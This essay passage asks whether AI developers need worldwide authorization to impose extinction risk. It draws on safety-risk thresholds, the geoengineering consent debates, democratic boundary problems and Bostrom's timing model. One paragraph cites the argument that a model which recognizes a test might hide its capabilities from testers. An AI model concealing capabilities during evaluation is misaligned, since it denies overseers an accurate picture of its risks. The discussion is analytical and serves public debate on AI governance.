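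Maheshwari and Nyholm base their own account on a dispute over self-driving cars. In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr O'Polka, whose wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states with stricter rules, such as California, and nothing required them to consult residents.

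Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the company wronged the residents by dominating them, even though the car did not hurt the boy. One person dominates another by holding unchecked power over them, even without using it. A slave with a kind master may be able to do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind. This helps explain why Anthropic's decision to delay its next model did not answer the complaint against the company. People may be safer during the delay, but they still depend on the company's goodwill. Paying them would not end that dependence either. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people who bear a risk a role in the decision, and building institutions that can check whoever imposes it.

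That is a weaker demand than consent from each person. A developer under effective public control could expose people who had voted against the project to risk without dominating them. But Maheshwari and Nyholm concede that their account might condemn a game of frisbee in the park, since the players slightly endanger passers-by without asking them. They reply that the benefits can outweigh the domination in such cases. That reply seems right for frisbee, but it leaves open how large a risk has to be before the benefits no longer excuse it.

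### Where the threshold lies

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, classes them as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. Above that limit, HSE treats a risk as unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. HSE still relies on this framework.

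A one-off 2% chance of death is 200 times HSE's annual limit for the public of 1 in 10,000. HSE's other guidelines give similarly large multiples.

| HSE guideline | Annual probability | How many times larger a one-off 2% risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for a worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| Risk of death that is broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
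| Upper limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 100 |

The comparison is between a one-time risk and a yearly limit, so the time period matters. Someone exposed to the public limit every year would take about 200 years to accumulate a 2% risk of death. Spread evenly over a decade, a 2% risk would still be 20 times the limit each year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, or roughly 100 times the limit.

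HSE describes these figures as guidelines to use with common sense, and it did not write them with human extinction in mind. A 2% risk of death is also less unusual for an individual than the table suggests. HSE puts the background risk at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so an average person faces a 2% risk every two years. If AI halved that background risk, a person who cared only about their own survival would make up for the 2% in about four years. But ordinary deaths, unlike extinction, leave other people alive, and most people also care whether their children and everyone else survive.

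The threshold for extinction should therefore probably be lower than the one for individual deaths. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction still means 800,000 expected deaths. People may also reasonably give extra weight to avoiding very large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of preferring a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, even though the second has half the expected deaths. HSE believes that society rejects some hazards because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Häggström doesn't name a figure for extinction, but he puts his own limit far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below the current risk, which he judges to be at least 10%.

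HSE also based its limits partly on political judgment. Its guideline for accidents that kill 50 or more people came from the case of the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged that danger just tolerable after improvements. A government accountable to the residents made the decision without each resident's consent.

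### Whether developers have a justification

A developer who exceeds any plausible threshold without consent needs a strong justification. Aaronson offers the beginnings of one. When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, he asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. Those inventions transformed the lives of people who had no say in them. But the people who sold printing presses didn't think there was a 10% chance that the presses would kill everyone, so the precedent is a much better justification for causing upheaval without consent than for risking extinction.

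He also points out that stopping a technology can be dangerous. Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world, but in his view they made it more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause climate change. Even if he blames the activists too much, they affected the risks faced by people who had never been consulted. Someone who blocks a life-saving AI system would do the same. Many philosophers think creating a new danger is worse than leaving an old one in place, but a ban still needs its own justification.

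In 2023 Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured going ahead with extreme caution. If he is right about both probabilities, AI might not reduce humanity's chance of survival. But if the risk of extinction were 10% or 25%, AI would have to prevent much larger dangers to offset it. In a later post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had and that the least he could do was "update".

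Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he argues that safety tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers everything users will try, a model that recognizes a test might hide what it can do, and testers have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. He calls tests of a model that might deceive its testers "strictly speaking, useless". That seems too strong, since a test can still reveal a danger that the model fails to hide. But passing the tests is weak evidence that a risk is tiny. Nobody can run trials of human extinction, and even for an ordinary machine, engineers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

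Developers clearly lack consent from the people they put at risk. Whether they have a strong justification is more disputed, because it depends on forecasts of what AI will do and what would happen without it. An ambulance driver who runs a red light can justify endangering strangers without their consent, but the law sets out when he may do it, and a court can check afterwards whether he drove with enough care. A developer who accepts an extinction risk relies on its own forecast, and nobody would be left to review that decision if it caused extinction.

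## The objection that worldwide authorization is impossible

Developers have not asked the world's permission to risk extinction, and some people think the world has no way of giving it.

Philosophers and social scientists have already had much of this argument about solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by releasing fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It might cost only $5–50 billion a year, so one country acting alone could change the climate for everyone. Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues (2013), in *Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won’t mix*, argued that it would favour autocratic government, because someone would have to take decisions for the whole planet and people would have little chance to opt out. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018), in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*,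 replied that democratic institutions could govern it, though they did not predict that this would happen. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a government could wind down a geoengineering programme that went badly, whereas human extinction would be irreversible.

### A veto for eight billion people

Medical consent gives "a single non-expert" a veto, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. That works in a hospital because the operation is on one person. If the same rule covered AI, a single refusal among eight billion people would stop a project. Some people would certainly refuse, and others would demand huge payments for their consent.

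Letting a majority accept the risk for everyone would remove the individual veto, but Häggström cites Hansson's view that this would no longer be informed consent, because individuals would have lost the right to opt out. Anyone who demands humanity's informed consent must therefore either block nearly every large project or let some people bear a risk they refused.

A universal veto would also block bans. Horton and colleagues give the example of a new law that forbids a factory to pollute. If the factory's owners could opt out, the pollution would continue. Similarly, anyone who wanted superintelligence could veto a ban on it, so the rule would preserve whatever was already happening.

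Horton and colleagues conclude that critics of geoengineering apply the wrong standard of consent. Democracy requires the consent of the governed, which is much less demanding than the consent a surgeon needs. They quote Rousseau, who held that only the founding agreement of a state must be unanimous. After that, citizens are bound even by laws they voted against. They accept the state's authority by living there, so someone who dislikes a tax can emigrate but can't stay and be exempt from it.

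This answer is good for a country but weaker for the planet, because humanity never made a founding agreement and nobody can emigrate from the Earth. Horton and colleagues think the same reasoning extends to global institutions to the extent that they reflect democratic values, but no existing institution reflects those values well enough for the reasoning to extend easily.

There are also kinds of consent that don't require asking each person. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, distinguishes three:

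- Explicit consent is what a patient gives by signing a form. Wong considers it practically impossible to get from everyone whom geoengineering would affect, and he asks how it could be voluntary when people can't opt out.
- Implied consent is what people show by accepting something similar. If a town welcomes a chemical plant, a planner might infer that it would accept another technology with the same level of risk.
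- Hypothetical consent, which Simmons thought too weak to give a state the right to rule, is what people would agree to under suitable conditions.

Wong criticizes the "unwarranted leap" from people's inability to decide directly on geoengineering to the conclusion that it must be illegitimate. But he also finds problems with implied and hypothetical consent. Implied consent depends on somebody's judgment that two risks are alike, and whoever makes that judgment decides for everyone else. A woman who drives to work accepts a small chance of dying on the road, but it doesn't follow that she accepts the same chance of dying along with her children and everyone she knows. Wong raises much the same doubt about hypothetical consent as Simmons does.

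Wong also describes a proposal by the researchers David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer, who first recommended informed consent for geoengineering but later abandoned it. They now call for a decision by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No individual could veto such a decision, so the veto argument rules out informed consent from each person but allows a collective decision, provided that someone can say who belongs to the collective.

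### Who would get a vote

The boundary problem is that a vote cannot decide who is entitled to vote unless someone has already decided who may vote in it. Arrhenius illustrates this with Northern Ireland in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. A referendum there, or in the whole United Kingdom, could have given democratic support to the existing border. An Irish nationalist would not have been persuaded, because he thought the border itself was arbitrary. He and his unionist opponent could both be sincere democrats, and another referendum to choose the electorate would raise the same question. The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy cannot solve this problem, because it is a way for a group to make decisions and so presupposes that the group exists.

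Many theorists of democracy turn to the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Arrhenius shows its appeal with an imaginary referendum. The American government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and asks all its citizens to choose between the Nevada desert, where the fallout would land on Americans, and a site by the border, where the wind would carry all of it into Mexico. Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border site, and the Mexicans who would die from the fallout have no vote.

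The all-affected principle can also seem absurd. The political scientist Robert Dahl called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but also recalled a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in American elections. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) traces how later writers have dealt with such cases. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts the consequence and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that a principle that includes everyone can't draw boundaries between electorates, which is what theorists wanted it for.

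The risk of extinction largely removes the need to work out who is affected. Someone must decide which villages a dam affects, but a decision that might kill everyone affects everyone alive. People not yet born raise a separate difficulty. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* examines whether votes should be weighted by how much a person has at stake, but that question matters little here. A child would lose more years than a pensioner, and a man with an incurable disease might have more to gain from AI than either, but each of them could lose their life, so equal votes seem reasonable.

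The rest of the boundary problem is a dispute about facts, because people who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about who should get a vote. If LeCun is right that the danger is negligible, releasing a new model is an ordinary business decision, and someone in Peru has no more claim to vote on it than on the design of a phone. If Hubinger is right that the danger is not negligible, someone in Peru has as much claim to vote as anyone in California.

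Even if the world agreed on who should have a vote, collecting those votes would be hard. More than a billion people live under governments they can't vote out. If their rulers vote for them in an international body, it records the people's agreement although nobody asked them. If the body excludes those rulers, their subjects bear the risk with no representative at all. Horton and colleagues point out that states can treat each other fairly without governing their own people democratically, and vice versa. A group of dictatorships could decide something among themselves by a fair vote, and one powerful democracy could force its will on weaker ones.

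An unelected government's refusal of an extinction risk may deserve more respect than its acceptance, because refusing protects its people's lives, whereas accepting endangers lives that aren't the government's to risk. Similarly, a neighbour who is looking after your daughter can stop her from going skydiving without asking you, but he can't sign her up for it.

Arrhenius answers Whelan more generally by separating democracy as an ideal from democracy as a practical method of making decisions. The all-affected principle may be unworkable as a method and still be right as an ideal, in which case people can use it to rank the methods they have. By that standard, a treaty that a hundred governments negotiated in public would come closer to authorization than a vote of one company's board. Fung and Gray add that people can have influence without a vote, for instance through a right to speak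 at hearings or a law that requires decision-makers to examine the effects on outsiders.

Goodin's *Global democracy* defends the idea of democracy on a world scale against the charge that it is unrealistic. Within countries, the vote was widened late in the history of democracy, after rulers had accepted limits on their arbitrary power and had begun to answer to somebody for what they did. Critics who picture one person, one vote for the whole world are picturing that late stage. AI developers could accept similar limits and accountability long before anyone organized a world election. That would be a real improvement, but it would not mean that the world's people had authorized the developers' decisions.

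### Voting on a risk that experts dispute

Voters can hardly be well informed about a risk when experts' estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Waiting for better information may not help, because the information voters most need may not exist until after they have voted. Szerszynski and colleagues argue that large-scale geoengineering would always be partly an experiment, because its effects on a chaotic climate would only show up after deployment. Similarly, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it.

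Horton and colleagues reply that uncertainty is hard for every form of government, so critics would have to show that it is harder for democracies than for the alternatives. If no one knows the probability of extinction, the chief executive of OpenAI doesn't know it either. A patient can give informed consent to join the trial of an experimental drug even if her doctors don't know whether it works, as long as they tell her so. She may also reasonably refuse because they don't know.

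Voters also wouldn't have to answer the scientific questions. In the United States, independent commissions of experts have recommended which military bases to close, and Congress has made the final decision. For AI, this order might be reversed. The public would first decide how much risk to accept, say one in a million, and scientists would then judge whether a particular system was below that level. According to Horton and colleagues, studies of public discussions about geoengineering have found that ordinary people can understand the technical issues well enough to take part.

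Another objection is that a project's purpose can change after people consent to it. Szerszynski and colleagues expect the purposes of geoengineering to shift, perhaps from slowing global warming to gaining a military advantage, which would undermine any claim that the public had agreed beforehand. Horton and colleagues answer that policies often outgrow their original purposes. Countries set up the international whaling regime to make whaling sustainable, for example, but it became an effort to end whaling. That answer is weaker when the new purpose is more dangerous. Approving a superintelligence for medical research does not mean approving one for weapons, so permission would need conditions and would have to end if a developer broke them.

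### What a majority may stake

If all eight billion people on Earth understood the issue and voted 60% to 40% to accept a 2% risk of extinction, 3.2 billion of them would still have refused. Requiring a larger majority would reduce that number, but not to zero.

Democracies sometimes endanger people who voted no. Horton and colleagues say people generally regard conscription, taxes and the compulsory purchase of land as compatible with democracy, and they doubt that geoengineering would violate anyone's rights more seriously. Conscription is the best precedent for a vote on extinction risk, because a conscript may die in a war he opposed. But governments usually justify conscription as a defence against an enemy, and they don't send children to the front. A vote to risk extinction for faster growth would endanger children without defending anyone. The comparison would be stronger if superintelligence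 were the only protection against some greater danger.

People who lose an ordinary vote can also try again. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Horton and colleagues cite, says democracy is stable partly because no party is out of power for good and no policy is ruled out for ever. Ball also relies on second chances. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that the people have an impulse and the government responds to it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued against this way of thinking in a debate with Ball. He said societies could learn from their mistakes with fire and cars, but they don't sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and wait to see what happens.

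Democracies also make plenty of decisions that they can't reverse, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir or going to war. They often hold longer debates and require larger majorities for such decisions, but they are still allowed to make them. A public that votes against building superintelligence can change its mind next year, which it can't do if it votes in favor and the AI kills everyone. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to set stricter requirements for accepting the risk than for refusing it, and if the risk is large, perhaps no majority would be big enough.

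### The power to enforce a refusal

A body that could authorize superintelligence would also need the power to stop it, just as a park keeper can't really give permission if everybody ignores his refusals. That power could itself be dangerous.

Ball raised this objection in October 2025 against the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus and public support. The blogger thezvi, who had signed the statement, reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball called it counterproductive and silly. Ball argued that any real policy to carry it out would be unpleasant to sign. He said somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the world coordinated, and that coordination would mean a global organization whose power almost nothing could check. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser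 on AI, endorsed the argument.

Ball later gave the steps in more detail in a debate with Tegmark, rebroadcast on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He argued that a ban requires a law, and the law must define superintelligence. That definition would probably also cover systems that people want, such as one that solves open problems in mathematics and speeds up science. To learn whether superintelligence is safe, somebody must build much of it under controlled conditions. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this, which Ball describes in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* as "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel".

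The blogger Scott Alexander defended stating a shared aim before anyone has worked out how to achieve it. He also asked why the arrangement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to ban child labour, which people rightly made without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour were far easier to put into practice.

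Ball also wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about the condition that someone must prove it safe, because he couldn't see how research would continue in the meantime. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement. He had assumed that its organizers included the condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball.

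In the debate, Tegmark proposed avoiding the problem of definition by requiring developers to satisfy independent experts that their systems' harms were acceptably small, as drug companies do with a new medicine. He pointed out that a law written after the thalidomide disaster to ban drugs that cause missing limbs would have let through a drug that caused missing kidneys. Ball replied that aviation regulators certify specific things, such as the materials in a turbine blade, and that nobody knows the equivalent for a general-purpose AI system. He also expected that industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to protect themselves.

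Ball is right that somebody would have to enforce a ban, but global rules don't always require a world government. Horton and colleagues use the example of the Montreal Protocol, under which every country agreed to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be a harder case, because a country that cheated might gain a decisive advantage and inspections would need to be more intrusive.

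Power may become concentrated even without a powerful global body. Ball himself told Wiblin that he worries about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion. How he and his critics weigh these dangers depends largely on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Asked in the debate for his probability of doom, Ball said 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. A global authority with few checks might well be the greater danger if the probability is 0.01%, but probably not if it is 10%.

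### If nobody can give permission

If the objection is right and no person or institution can authorize an extinction risk, some people would conclude that nobody may take the risk, and others that authorization is the wrong test of whether taking it is permissible.

*The Ethics of Geoengineering*, a university course outline, sets out the view that no decision to go ahead with geoengineering is permissible unless it represents all the people of the world. On this view, changing poor people's climate without their consent would be wrong even if they benefited. The outline also describes a fair procedure for making such a decision as very difficult to design, and the view implies that geoengineering has to wait until someone designs one.

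The principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible doesn't release a developer from the duty to get the world's permission before building a system, because the developer can comply by not building it. If a woman arrives at a hospital unconscious after a car crash, surgeons may operate to save her life, but they may not take one of her kidneys for another patient. She can't consent to either operation, so the impossibility of consent can't be what makes the first one permissible. The surgeons may go ahead because the operation is for her sake and she would die if they waited.

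If authorization for AI is impossible, a developer still has to justify the risk by showing that its system serves the people it endangers and that waiting would be worse for them. The paralysis problem doesn't make authorization the wrong test, as long as only serious risks require it.

Defenders of the first conclusion can add that refraining needs no permission. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate but not to refrain from operating. Similarly, a developer that decides against building superintelligence takes away nothing the public already had. This asymmetry also solves the problem of the double veto, in which one person blocks the project and another blocks a ban on it, because a developer can stop without a ban.

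The reply is that stopping a technology can be dangerous too, as Aaronson said of nuclear power. Without superintelligence, people would go on dying of diseases it might have cured, and the threat from nuclear weapons and pandemics would remain. Horton and colleagues make a related point about geoengineering. Critics compare a world that uses it with a perfect democracy, when they should compare it with the actual world without it. That world is no more democratic, since nobody held a worldwide vote on global warming.

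Whether refusing to build superintelligence would raise or lower the risk of extinction depends on figures nobody knows. Suppose humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction from other causes, and superintelligence would cut this to 5%, but building it carries a 2% risk of its own. Building it would then lower the total risk to about 7%, so refusing would leave everyone in more danger. If the risk from other causes were only 1%, building superintelligence would leave people worse off even if it removed that risk entirely.

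A refusal might also carry less weight if the people refusing had caused the problem. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that others can override a refusal of solar geoengineering when those refusing are the main source of the emissions. This is plausible, because a country whose emissions are flooding an island has a weak claim to veto the island's defences. But the argument does little to help AI developers. Most people who would refuse superintelligence didn't cause the diseases it might cure, and they had no part in the race among developers, which the developers cite as a reason to continue.

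The asymmetry is weaker when refraining means stopping others. A company can decide for itself to stop, but a worldwide ban would coerce people who want to build superintelligence and might delay treatments that patients are hoping for. Governments already forbid dangerous activities on their own territory without consulting the rest of the world, so many national bans could add up to something close to a global refusal. But countries that tried to force another to join would need some authority to do so.

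Finally, much of the impossibility may be temporary. Informed consent from eight billion individuals will never be available, but a treaty or a representative assembly is only difficult to achieve. If one of a house's two owners is away, being unable to reach her doesn't entitle the other to sell it alone. He may have to wait until she returns, though he can repair the roof if it is falling in.

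## The objection that authorization is unnecessary

Many people think developers never needed the world's permission in the first place, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could give it.

The simplest argument that authorization is unnecessary is that AI won't kill everyone. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) came close to this view after a group of AI researchers and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They granted that recent progress might have made a future system more likely to go rogue, but thought most signatories expected such a system to require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They also thought people misusing AI were a likelier and earlier danger. They wrote that an executive who really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out should shut down the company's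 data centres immediately.

Despite these doubts, they did not conclude that developers could proceed without permission. They asked "whether there is, anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all", a question Lazar took up again with Pascal a year later.

The danger also looks less remote than it did in 2023. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The science writer Philip Ball still regards extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else, as he argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. If he is right, a new model needs no more permission than a new search engine, but an executive who believes the risk is 10% cannot use this argument as a defence.

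Other arguments against asking permission would apply even if the danger were real.

### Nobody voted on the printing press

Inventors introduced printing, electric light and the car without a vote, and most people are glad they did. Aaronson uses such examples to ask why AI companies should need permission when earlier entrepreneurs didn't. Some people add that the public would have chosen badly, and often quote Henry Ford, who supposedly said that if he had asked people what they wanted, they would have asked for faster horses.

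But Ford didn't expect his cars to kill everyone. Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, argued in 2024 that earlier inventors could hardly have consulted the public, because there was no way to reach most people before the printing press and the telegraph. Samuel also wrote that when a technology did threaten humanity as a whole, governments tried to control it together. They agreed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1967 they agreed not to station nuclear weapons in space. Scientists have held back too, as when the researchers behind the 1975 Asilomar conference organized a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

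Samuel thinks people can say whether some kinds of AI should exist at all without knowing how the systems work, much as someone who couldn't design a chemical plant can still object to having one next door. She doesn't want the public to settle the technical details of AI policy.

Even printing was less free than the argument suggests. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) notes that Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers in the 15th and 16th centuries but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. The example also shows that rulers have long claimed the right to license a new technology. Most people now think those rulers were wrong, which is a reason to be wary of licensing in general. But the rulers feared what people would read, and people could choose whether to read a Protestant pamphlet, whereas they cannot opt out of a humanity-wide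 risk from AI.

None of these precedents involved a worldwide vote. Diplomats negotiated the treaties, and some of them represented dictatorships. A defender of the AI companies could also point out that the closest precedent is the Manhattan Project, which went ahead in secret while its own physicists were considering whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But that shows only that a government once took such a risk without asking, not that it was entitled to.

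### Liberty and the majority

In a free society, people may generally do what the law does not forbid. Someone who opens a bookshop doesn't have to show that most of the town wants one.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley argues that putting everything to a vote would be dangerous. Suppose 80% of a town is Catholic and 10% is Muslim, and the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on every building, the mosque will probably never go up, because most voters believe it would teach a false religion. Masley calls this "homogenizing" democracy, in which the majority makes everyone live by its values. He prefers "pluralist" democracy, which gives people control over how they are governed but stops any group from imposing its idea of a good life on the rest.

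He applies the distinction to AI products. If a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest don't care, he sees no democratic reason to ban it. He is especially annoyed by opponents of data centres who say that "no one is asking for these", since a great many people use chatbots and some want more. He thinks calling those people out of touch excludes them from a debate they should be part of.

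This is a good argument for letting people use chatbots that their neighbours dislike, but Masley does not extend it to the risk of extinction. He worries that AI could impose existential risks that citizens "never signed up for" and would stop if they could. He thinks ordinary people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons. He does not care what the Taliban think a chatbot should say, but he accepts that even their opinions would become relevant if AI came to determine basically everything that happens on Earth.

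He accepts the same limit as John Stuart Mill, who defended individual liberty but allowed society to restrain people to prevent harm to others. Unlike a mosque, which does no harm to a Catholic who stays away from it, an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used a computer.

The fact that building advanced AI is legal also does little to support the objection. Insulating pipes with asbestos was legal for most of the 20th century, but a manufacturer who knew that the dust was killing people could not justify selling asbestos by pointing out that no statute had banned it yet.

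The journalist Derek Thompson put a version of this objection to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. American law doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons, so Thompson asked why it should let them build AI. Clark answered that AI is more like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories.

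Clark is right that a ban on AI in general would stop a lot of harmless work. But nobody would let a scooter factory also make warheads just because most of its products were safe. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes the stricter position stated in its title. A less drastic option is to require permission only for systems that might be able to cause a catastrophe. That would restrict only a handful of very large companies, but somebody would have to decide which systems need permission, and Dean Ball raised the same difficulty about defining superintelligence.

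### Using a chatbot as consent

ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. According to Masley, about a quarter of Americans now say they use chatbots daily, and half of web developers in one poll said they use AI daily. Some people conclude from this use that the public has already consented to what the companies are doing.

Samuel rejects this for three reasons. Consent normally means informed consent, and many users know little about the costs of AI, such as the electricity it consumes. Many also feel they have no choice. Samuel says she is on the social network X only because her job as a journalist seems to require it, and people adopt AI for similar reasons. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, likewise finds that people have taken up AI out of fear of being left behind, with little idea where it will lead them. Finally, someone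 who agrees to use a particular AI system hasn't agreed to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence.

The first two reasons are weaker than they look. People buy cars and take out mortgages without fully understanding them, and many chatbot users are under no pressure and just like having help with a letter or a shopping list. If ignorance and social pressure always invalidated consent, hardly any purchase would be valid.

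Using an AI product doesn't amount to endorsing superintelligence, even for a well-informed user who loves the product. A woman who buys a kettle hasn't agreed to let the manufacturer test explosives at the end of her street, even if her money helped to pay for them. People can value AI products and still have misgivings about where AI is going. Masley reports that for most of the things people use AI for, more of them say it helps than say it hurts. Americans nonetheless think it more likely to make society worse.

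Even if every user consented to the risk, they could do so only for themselves. If a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, three quarters don't, and some people have never used one. Their failure to object doesn't count as consent. In 1748, David Hume rejected a similar claim, that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule by remaining on board when the only way to leave is to jump into the sea.

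### What people would agree to if they understood

A more ambitious argument is that people would accept the risk if they thought clearly about the alternative. If superintelligence is not built, everyone now alive will die, mostly of disease or old age. Building it might prevent that.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will kill the patient if untreated, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either.

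In his simplest model, people must launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, an average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death is so low that a person who kept it for life would live about 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Writing *x* for the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

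(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to about 33%.

These limits depend on how long a person would live anyway. The middle row below uses Bostrom's averages, and the other rows apply the same calculation to an older and a younger person.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking if success gives 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking if success adds 20 years |
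|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 60 | 96% | 25% |

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. The wait that gives the highest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research shrinks it, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates without superintelligence (1/40) and with it (1/1,400). If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years when the risk starts at 50%, about eight months when it starts at 20%, and no time at all when it starts at 10%. In more elaborate versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once there is a real system to study. He often finds it best to develop the capability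 quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

The results of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* depend on counting only the interests of people alive now. The paper sets aside future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct and gain nothing from a cure for ageing in 2030. Bostrom said in an online discussion of the paper that he would not argue that this standpoint is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it is worth examining as one part of a more complicated view.

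Bostrom's argument is about when superintelligence would be good for people, and he doesn't claim that this entitles anyone to launch it on their behalf. He writes that nobody has full control over the timing and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. To use his figures to show that permission is unnecessary, someone would have to assume both that people would accept whatever raises their life expectancy and that there is then no need to ask them.

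Both steps are doubtful. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even if they also received $10,000. The toss wouldn't change their life expectancy and would make them richer, but most people are too cautious with their lives to take it. People also care about others, so an old man might gain from an early launch and still prefer to wait for his granddaughter's sake.

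Häggström is 58, so Bostrom's model gives him more reason to hurry than it gives a student. He has read the paper and knows the subject well. Yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and worries that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he is 65. He may be misjudging the odds, but nobody can claim that he would agree if he understood the argument.

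People are not very good at guessing what others would accept. Bostrom cites a 1998 study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. The people responsible for deciding on their behalf consistently underestimated this reluctance. If people close to a patient can misjudge how much she values her remaining time, an AI company is unlikely to do better for eight billion strangers.

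A more basic problem, which Simmons raised about governments, is that people haven't agreed to something just because they would agree to it. Bostrom's heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation. Even a surgeon who is certain that it would extend his life has to ask him, and must not operate if he says no. Superintelligence would amount to a single operation on everyone, so a developer couldn't treat only the people who agreed to it.

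Averages can also hide who is harmed. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that *x* could stand for the share of humanity that dies rather than the chance that everybody does. The calculation would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% their 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Even if nobody knew beforehand who would survive, so that the launch raised each person's life expectancy, it would be absurd to tell the 97% that they had in effect consented.

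### If someone will build it anyway

Barnett and colleagues, who run the company Mechanize, argue that humanity has much less control over technology than it thinks. They compare technological development to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but the water will still reach the bottom. If they are right about AI, it might make no sense to ask who authorized it, because no one could have prevented it.

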